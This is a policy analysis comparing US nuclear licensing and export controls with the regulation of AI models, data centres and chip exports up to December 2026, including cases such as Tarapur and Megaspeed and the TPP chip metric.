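The Commerce Department ran the first federal scheme, which President Joe Biden created by executive order in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. Developers had to tell the department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

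In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn this into a permanent rule with quarterly reports. The rule would have covered clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Companies would also have reported training runs planned for the next six months, so officials would have known of some runs before they began. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and BIS never completed the rule. Neither the order nor the rule would have let the government stop a training run.

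By the spring of 2026 some of Trump's officials were considering stronger measures. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). In May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed in June, Executive Order 14409, cut the proposed period for government review from 90 days to 30.

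Under the order, developers may submit a model for security testing up to 30 days before they release it. The National Security Agency leads work on a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the results determine which models the scheme covers. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks that month, but it used export law to do so.

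Just Security argues that the order solves the hardest technical problem of a licensing system but leaves the scheme voluntary. Officials can check fairly objectively whether a model finds and exploits a software flaw, so they could base a binding rule on that test. A voluntary scheme reaches only developers who are willing to cooperate. The argument is strong for cyberattacks but weaker for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where experts still disagree about how to measure what a model can do.

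### State laws and bills in Congress

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

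The Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026 by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is the bill that most closely resembles a licence in its timing. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to enter each frontier model in a public registry and give the NSA access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that withheld access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

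But the NSA could not block a release. The developer could ignore its advice and release the model after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished. The bill covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It sets no training threshold. A new federal board would design the tests and revise them over time, a power similar to the AEC's to decide which equipment counted as a reactor. This approach can keep up with changes in technology, but a developer may not know while training a model whether the law will cover it.

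An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the job to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons laboratories. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to take part in the department's testing programme before releasing their most advanced models, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A poor result would not by itself make the release illegal. Representative Maloy's proposal for tests of nuclear-related risks at the national laboratories is narrower.

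Warner's package also includes a bill that would require data centres drawing 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use, which federal agencies would publish. A 25-megawatt site could run roughly 18,000 H100s, nearly twice as many as a company needs to reach 10^26 operations in four months. The bill would therefore produce a public list of most of the places where someone could train a very large model, although its purpose is environmental and sites would not have to report anything about their chips or training runs.

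The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would go beyond licensing. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the field. Leading AI companies, by contrast, have proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. King & Spalding report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies.

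| Measure | Applies to | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023 | Clusters and models | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS rule proposed in 2024 | Clusters and models | Quarterly reports, including planned training runs | Never completed |
| California SB 53 | Models | Safety framework and incident reports | In force |
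| New York RAISE Act | Models | Safety framework and faster incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Models | Similar duties, with audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models | Voluntary testing before release | In force |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Models | Compulsory testing before release | Not passed |
| Secure AI Act | Models | NSA access 21 days before release | Not passed |
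| Warner's data-centre bill | Data centres | Reports on electricity and water | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Models and their development | Ban on superintelligence and a pause | Not passed |

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Apart from the data-centre bill, every measure now in force or before Congress is mainly about models. The government has abandoned the only two federal measures that treated large collections of chips inside the country as a security matter. Domestic federal policy has since moved towards examining what companies make with the chips.

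The tests before release also come at the point that worried Justice Douglas, when a developer may already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and investors and customers are waiting. An official who finds a serious problem with 21 days to go will be under heavy pressure to call it manageable. A rule modeled on the construction permit would apply before the developer commits the chips and the money, and leave the firmer judgement for later. The reports on planned training runs that BIS proposed in 2024 would have been a small step in that direction.

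### The charge that licensing stifled nuclear power

Representative Khanna has called for a federal AI agency modelled on nuclear regulation. Opponents reply that nuclear licensing stifled the industry, and they have some evidence. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew about sevenfold. The construction permit review, which one utility executive called "a modern day Spanish Inquisition", lengthened on average from about a year to more than eighteen months.

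Licensing and building a reactor became much slower and more expensive, as two plants in New England show. The owners of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960, without any protest. The plant cost $39 million for 175 megawatts. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and got their operating licence in 1990, after long legal proceedings. Seabrook cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, about five times as much per megawatt as Yankee Rowe after adjusting for inflation. After 1978 the NRC received no applications to build reactors for almost thirty years.

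A 1994 study for an industry group accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". Ivan Selin, then its chairman, accepted that the NRC had helped to raise operating costs and might have gone further than safety justified.

The timing fits the charge less well. Utilities ordered 72 reactors between 1965 and 1968 under the same Act and two-step procedure, partly because General Electric and Westinghouse were selling complete plants at fixed prices. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on those plants. Many of the new reactors were designed to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had run one much larger than 200. Power companies also had trouble with giant coal-fired stations, which needed no nuclear licence.

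After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive, so utilities had less reason to order large plants of any kind. New applications stopped in 1978, a year before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The stricter rules that followed made plants already under construction more expensive, but they cannot have caused the halt.

Seabrook is also an awkward example for critics of federal licensing, because one major obstacle was the state of Massachusetts, which refused to help plan an evacuation of the area around the plant. In 1988 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a reactor without a state's cooperation, and it used the new rules to let Seabrook open.

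The NRC later tried to remove the uncertainty the utilities had complained about in 1954 by creating a single licence to build and run a plant. Congress endorsed the change in 1992. The first reactors completed this way, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were licensed in 2012 after a review of almost four years. Licensing was slow, but construction was a much larger problem, and the units opened about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost.

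The laser enrichment plant in Kentucky is a more recent test. Global Laser Enrichment applied on 4 August 2025 (gHale, 2026, *KY Uranium Enrichment Plant Gains License Approval*), and the NRC granted the licence on 30 November 2026. The 16-month review finished two months early and took half as long as earlier reviews of commercial enrichment plants, even though laser enrichment is one of the most sensitive technologies in the nuclear industry. *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that one licence covers both construction and operation.

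Money has been at least as great an obstacle for the company as the regulator, both for this plant and for an earlier one. *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the company has not made a final decision to invest in the $1.76 billion project and hopes to start production in 2030. At full output the plant could supply 47 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025. The company received a licence for a similar plant in North Carolina in 2012 but never built it, because the market for enriched uranium was weak.

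Licensing slowed nuclear power and raised its cost, especially when the regulator was short of staff or changed the rules during construction, but it does not explain most of the industry's decline. Even the NRC's best recent pace would be too slow for reviewing each new AI model. The Kentucky review took 16 months. That is short for an enrichment plant, which runs for decades on one licence, but a leading AI company replaces its best model several times in 16 months. A review of that length could fit the construction schedule of a large data centre, but if every new model needed one, most would be obsolete before they reached the market.

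## Permission to export nuclear material and permission to export AI chips

The 1954 Act required a licence to export a reactor as well as to build one, but an export licence was harder to get. An American utility needed only the AEC's approval, while a foreign utility also needed its government to sign an agreement with the United States and promise not to use what it bought for weapons. Congress adopted these rules after eight years of allowing almost no nuclear exports, and it tightened them in 1978. Chip export controls are four years old, and officials have loosened and tightened them several times without a vote in Congress.

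### From embargo to agreements for cooperation

The 1946 Act kept knowledge as well as fissile material in the country. Section 10 barred exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against weapons existed, which Congress never did. The AEC did supply foreign laboratories with radioactive isotopes for research, though even that caused a political row in 1949.

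Britain had the most to lose from the Act. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1943 to pool the two countries' work on the bomb, and in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war. Few members of Congress knew of these secret agreements when they voted for the Act. Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that he would never have proposed it if he had seen them. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. The embargo slowed Britain, a close ally, but did not stop it or the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949.

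By 1954, the United States no longer had the monopoly that the ban was meant to protect. Congress replaced the ban with a requirement, in section 123 of the new Act, that any major nuclear export be covered by an agreement for cooperation. Each agreement set out what the United States would supply and for how long. The buyer's government guaranteed that it would keep the material secure, would not use it for weapons or any other military purpose, and would not pass it on except as the agreement allowed. The President had to find in writing that the agreement would promote the common defence and security without unreasonable risk. The text then went to the Joint Committee for thirty days, after which the AEC could license individual shipments.

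Turkey signed the first agreement in June 1955, and several dozen countries followed within a few years. A typical early agreement limited the buyer to six kilograms of uranium-235 for a research reactor, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 per cent, far below the level usually used in bombs. Agreements for power reactors came later and covered much larger amounts. At first, American inspectors checked that buyers kept their promises, but the IAEA gradually took over after it was founded in 1957.

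### The conditions of 1978

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor used American heavy water, which helps sustain the chain reaction. India had promised both suppliers to use their goods for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The episode exposed a weakness in the 1954 system. A supplier could put safeguards (inspections and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted material) on the items it sold, but the buyer could run other reactors and plants without any.

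The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 closed this gap for countries without nuclear weapons. After a grace period of up to two years, such a country could buy American reactors or fuel only if it accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those developed without American help.

Other conditions applied to the exports themselves. The buyer needed American consent before it could send the material to a third country or reprocess used fuel, which chemically separates the plutonium. The buyer had to guard the material properly and could not use it in any explosive device, even for a stated peaceful purpose. New agreements had to give the United States the right to demand its goods back if the buyer tested a device or broke its safeguards commitments. These conditions covered both the original shipment and any fissile material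 produced with American fuel or in American reactors.

Under the Act, the State Department also gives the executive branch's view of whether an export would harm the common defence and security, and the NRC decides whether the export meets the criteria. If the NRC refuses or cannot decide, the President may authorise the export by executive order, but only after finding that refusal would seriously damage American efforts against proliferation or otherwise endanger security. The President must then send Congress an explanation and wait sixty days. In 1978 Congress could stop the shipment during those sixty days if both chambers voted against it.

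Four parts of the government now share responsibility for nuclear exports. The NRC licenses exports of reactors, their main components and nuclear material. The Department of Energy authorises the transfer of nuclear know-how, such as help with designing a plant. The State Department leads the negotiation of agreements for cooperation. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, such as certain pumps and machine tools, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. The Commerce bureau that does this, BIS, also controls exports of AI chips.

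### Fuel for Tarapur

India's case soon tested the new law. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to the Tarapur power station, which General Electric had built north of Bombay. Tarapur was under IAEA safeguards, but other Indian nuclear plants were not, and India refused to open them to inspectors.

In April 1978, six weeks after the Act became law, the NRC's four sitting commissioners split two to two over a shipment of about 7.6 tonnes of fuel, which meant no licence. President Jimmy Carter authorised the export a week later, and in July the House of Representatives rejected a resolution to stop it by 227 votes to 181. The NRC approved another shipment in 1979 by three votes to two.

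By 1980 the grace period had ended. In May all five members of the NRC voted to refuse two applications for about 38 tonnes of fuel, because India still did not accept full-scope safeguards. Carter overruled the NRC in June. Administration officials argued that a refusal would break the 1963 agreement and might free India from its promises, including the safeguards at Tarapur and the American say over the plutonium in its used fuel. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the previous December had also made the administration reluctant to quarrel with India. Opponents, among them Senator John Glenn, who had helped write the 1978 Act, replied that an exception in the first hard case would lead every other buyer to think the conditions were negotiable.

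The House voted against the export by 298 to 98 in September. Six days later the Senate let it go ahead by 48 votes to 46, and Carter won because both chambers had to object to block the export. But the dispute over later shipments continued until 1982, when the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France required safeguards at Tarapur but not at India's other plants.

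The strict law did not stop Carter from getting his way on Tarapur both times, but it made its conditions difficult to ignore. An independent agency refused in public, the President had to give reasons, and members of Congress had to vote on one identifiable shipment. Congress's role has since weakened. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar congressional veto in an immigration case, on grounds that also cover resolutions passed by both chambers without the President's signature. To block an export today, Congress would in practice have to pass a law over the President's likely veto.

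### Chip rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China chips above certain limits on calculating speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. The rules also covered the machines that make advanced chips. They aimed to cut China off from the future of AI and high-performance computing, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

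The limits were easy to work around. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the officials who wrote them underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and relied too heavily on interconnect speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. Nvidia legally designed versions of its best chips with slower interconnects for the Chinese market. In September 2023, the Chinese company Huawei also released a phone whose processor was made in China at a level of precision that the controls on chipmaking machines were supposed to prevent.

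A revision in October 2023 dropped the interconnect test and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified the changes by the need to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military. Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery. This was a step towards the nuclear approach, in which the buyer's identity matters as much as the destination.

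The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into three groups. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted 18 close allies and partners from most restrictions and shut out countries under an American arms embargo. Most other countries could import up to a national limit, equal to about 50,000 H100s by 2027. Companies that met American security standards could exceed that limit.

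It was also the first American export rule to cover model weights. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. This was the chip rule most like the nuclear system, because it offered access in exchange for good behaviour and controlled both the equipment and the valuable product made with it.

Most of the rule's provisions never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. Chip companies had objected, as had governments that did not want to be in the middle group. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left exporters unsure which parts still applied. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence everywhere,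 because that requirement was older than the abandoned rule.

### Licences for the H200

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls for China itself. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had worked from a presumption of denial, refusing an application unless the exporter gave an exceptional reason to approve it. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application for the H200, and for chips of similar or lower performance, on its merits. The change took effect on the day of publication, and BIS expected it to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

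The exporter must meet conditions, several of which protect American buyers more than they restrain Chinese ones. The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use factory capacity that American buyers need. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory, working in the United States, must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

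The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised users, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Nvidia told investors in February that the government had approved small sales to Chinese customers, and BIS licensed more in May. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy is hard to enforce and gives China powerful chips it could not otherwise buy. Once the chips are in China, the American government relies largely on reports from the buyer and seller.

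No provision in the rule resembles full-scope safeguards. A Chinese company can buy H200s for one data centre and train whatever it likes in another on Chinese-made or smuggled chips. Under the nuclear rules, by contrast, India faced a refusal in 1980 because of plants that had no American equipment.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese developers could still rent American chips over the internet. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, American officials had held for nearly twenty years that selling cloud computing power is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access, but it still needed the Senate's approval. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* traces the bill to a gap that many people saw in the bureau's powers.

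BIS acted without it in November, by regulating the chips instead of the rental. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The measure is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period.

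The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of goods to a forbidden buyer. American companies that build data centres there are largely exempt but must file reports. The rule removed most of the 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

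At 760 H100s, the export threshold is far stricter than anything officials have proposed at home. The unfinished domestic rule of 2024 would have started at about 100,000 and required only reports. The export rule also seems to leave a gap, because it covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. A Chinese company that cannot rent a thousand H100s in Malaysia without a licence may still be able to rent them in Virginia, as long as the cloud company does not know of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The bill that passed the House was meant to cover such rentals. Until it becomes law, only a rule for data centres inside the United States could close the gap.

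The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A quarrel over a company in Singapore partly explains this unusual arrangement.

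### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data-centre company that bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect it helped move some of them to China. According to reports cited by Johnson, its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion.

The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing what it called suspicious activity. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list of companies it would not sell to, and federal agents visited Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation. Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible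 false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

Few people outside the industry followed the case until November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down over a personal scandal. The scandal reportedly involved Alice Huang, who is not related to him and had left Megaspeed in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was passing chips to China, and Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang by the end of the month and announced larger export-control and security programmes shortly before he was due to appear before Congress (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

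Nobody has proved that Megaspeed broke the law. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against either company as of 11 November, and the joint statement referred only to crimes that "may have occurred". Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand aside while they build a case, so a slow criminal inquiry does not prove neglect. If Megaspeed only rented chips to Chinese customers from data centres outside China, it may have done nothing illegal at the time. Morrison Foerster consider the November rule's claims about the legality of such past arrangements contestable.

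Enforcement still failed because the government acted too late. Officials had suspicions in 2024 but did not ask the main supplier for its records until the following May. In the officials' own timeline, the first step that restricted Megaspeed's supply was Nvidia's decision to stop selling. More than a year after the visit to Singapore, the two departments still had not told the public where the chips were. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) presents evidence that restricted buyers obtained Nvidia hardware, though this alone does not show that Megaspeed supplied it.

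A buyer of American reactor fuel has to accept inspectors before the first shipment, and they return regularly to count the nuclear material. Federal agents visited Megaspeed once, after it had bought the chips. Nuclear inspections are not perfect, but they take place even when nobody suspects a violation.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon write some chip controls into law for the first time. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the armed forces, and the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act covers chip sales, the Chip Security Act covers location tracking, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment sold by allied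 countries.

The main obstacle to the chip measures was Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The measures now have a good chance of passing, because his was the last approval needed and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Overwatch measure would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 5 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text.

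An earlier House version of the Overwatch bill would have let Congress review each licence for thirty days and vote to block it, as it already can with large arms sales. This procedure resembles the one that forced the votes on Tarapur. A temporary ban on one class of chip is simpler and stricter, but it would leave decisions about older chips entirely to the executive branch.

### How the two export systems differ

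Chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch decide which goods need a licence and on what terms. The Act covers thousands of products and contains no criteria for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules without notice or public comment, as it did when it opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 chip. The criteria for nuclear exports are written into statute, and a President who wants to depart from them has to tell Congress why. The 2018 Act's flexibility is useful because chips change every year, but it also means that supporters of strict controls who are satisfied with today's chip rules have no assurance that those rules will last even a few months.

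The two systems have a small legal link. The section of the Commerce Department's regulations that contains the main chip controls also covers dual-use nuclear goods, so the January 2026 rule on the H200 cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act among its legal authorities. The same bureau therefore already applies both kinds of control, under different laws.

AI chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear goods, which is an advantage for export controls. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He estimates that a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from six firms.

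Belfield concludes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, but his figures count only the makers of parts and machinery. Enriched uranium itself also has few sellers. Four groups, one Russian, one Chinese, one French and one British-Dutch-German, now supply nearly all of the commercial market. In the 1960s the United States was almost the only supplier outside the communist countries, but it had lost that position by the end of the 1970s. American control of exports was strongest when buyers had no other supplier, and France's part in the Tarapur settlement shows how quickly that control can weaken once they have one.

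The United States also controls the chip supply less directly than it once controlled enriched uranium, which came from the AEC's own plants. A Taiwanese company makes most of the leading AI chips, using Dutch machines. The United States claims authority over these chips under the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software. The AEC could block an export by refusing to ship the uranium, but BIS depends on foreign companies to comply and on their governments to allow it.

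Belfield points out that rapid improvement in chips strengthens the seller's position, because a buyer cannot protect itself by stockpiling and a country that loses access falls behind within a few years. Tarapur's need for fresh fuel gave the United States a similar hold over India, which is why both sides argued for so long over shipments that were small by commercial standards.

The conditions that apply to nuclear material and AI chips after export have become more alike. Exporters need BIS's permission to send a controlled chip on to another country, and since November a data centre abroad may need a licence just to start serving a new customer, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. American consent rights over nuclear fuel work in much the same way, except that they also cover the plutonium the fuel produces. The nearest equivalent for AI was the 2025 framework's control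 on the weights of the most advanced models, which also covered models trained abroad if the developer used chips subject to American export law. BIS never enforced that control and has now withdrawn it.

The two systems differ most in their international backing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members to require safeguards on the nuclear goods they sell to countries without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the main exporting countries formed after India's test, agrees on common conditions for exports. The group did not adopt full-scope safeguards as a general condition until 1992, fourteen years after Congress did. In 2008 it made an exception for India at the request of the United States.

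No treaty covers AI chips. The United States has relied on persuading individual allies. According to CSIS, it exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands from some American rules if they adopted matching controls. The MATCH Act would put more pressure on allies. They have cooperated so far, partly because they share American worries about China and partly because they depend on American technology, but they have made no common promise comparable to the nuclear treaty.

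Belfield has proposed such a promise, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries that make advanced chips would sell large quantities only to states that regulate AI developers at home and let an international agency check that they do. Like the 1978 condition on nuclear exports, it would cover the buyer's whole system and not only the shipment. Belfield accepts that excluded countries would resent it, as some resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that it would encourage smuggling. The United States also could not meet the condition itself, because it has no such regulation of AI developers. By contrast, when Congress demanded safeguards from foreign buyers in 1978, American reactor owners had been subject to federal licensing and inspections for more than twenty years.

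### What the nuclear statute joined

From 1954 to 1974 the AEC licensed both domestic reactors, such as those in Illinois, and reactors for export, using the same definitions of fissile material and nuclear plant. It also applied the same broad test to both, since it could not license anything that would harm the common defence and security. The Joint Committee, with nine members from each chamber, handled almost all nuclear legislation and could send bills to both the House and the Senate. Members who wanted stricter export controls served on the same committee, with the same staff, as members who wanted more power stations at home.

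That unity did not last. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, a year before it passed the Non-Proliferation Act, and several departments now take part in export decisions. But the definitions survived, and the NRC still handles licensing for both domestic and exported plants.

| | Nuclear, 1954 to 1974 | Nuclear today | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | AEC | NRC, with Commerce for dual-use goods | Commerce |
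| Domestic licences | AEC | NRC | None |
| What the rules measure | Fissile material and nuclear plants | The same | Chip performance for exports; mostly training operations or model abilities at home |
| Main committees in Congress | Joint Committee | Several | Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs for exports; others for domestic rules |

AI law has never put chip exports and the oversight of models at home under a single authority. BIS licenses chip exports, while the National Security Agency leads the voluntary testing of models at home. Export officials look at how fast a chip is, whereas state regulators in California look at how many operations went into training a model, and neither group has much use for the other's measurements. Senator Scott could hold up the chip provisions because export controls belong to the Banking Committee, which has no general responsibility for the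 safety of AI models.

The division causes practical problems, including one with the H200 rule. BIS has to know how many of each chip American customers have received in order to apply the 50 per cent limit. It also has to know what those customers are waiting for in order to judge whether a sale would delay their orders. It gets these facts from the exporter, the party with the most to gain from a licence. BIS says it will check the figures, but it has no domestic register to check them against. The AEC did not have this problem with fissile material because it had licensed every holder in the country.

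## How the two technologies are measured, counted and tracked

Regulators need a way to measure a technology before they can license or track it. Fissile material, AI chips and training runs can each be measured with a short formula, but officials can check the result far more easily for uranium or chips than for a training run.

### The formula for fissile material

The NRC applies its strictest rules to anyone who holds a "formula quantity" of material that could go into a bomb. NRC's *Formula quantity* sets the limit at 5,000 grams, calculated like this:

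grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts toward the limit only if it is in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counts for more because a bomb needs less of them. For example, if a laboratory holds 2,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,300 grams of plutonium, the plutonium counts as 3,250 grams. The total is then 5,250 grams, so the strictest rules apply, even though the laboratory has only 3,300 grams of the two materials and neither would reach the limit alone.

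Lighter rules apply to much smaller quantities. Under the NRC's current accounting regulations, eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985), a holder of more than 500 grams of plutonium falls into a middle category, and a holder of more than 15 grams into a low one. Anyone with even one gram has to report it.

The NRC uses another formula to decide who needs written accounting procedures. It multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of the enrichment to give "effective kilograms". A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent comes to 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90 per cent comes to 810. The second tonne contains about 22 times as much uranium-235 but counts for about 500 times as much, because it is much closer to being usable in a weapon.

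### The formula for chips

BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Many AI chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so including the length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different length.

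An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, more than three times the main licensing limit of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the rules changed in 2023, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit |
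|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 330% |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 330% |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 433% |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its definition of a controlled chip, adding a lower tier that starts at a TPP of 2,400 for many chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under that threshold, which it did by 32 points. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which matters a lot when a trained model is answering users. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so it understated the H20's performance at that work. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

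The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on memory speed to the one on TPP. A chip now qualifies for case-by-case review for China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200's memory moves 4,800 gigabytes a second. The memory in AMD's MI325X moves 6,000, and the chip's TPP is 1 per cent below the limit.

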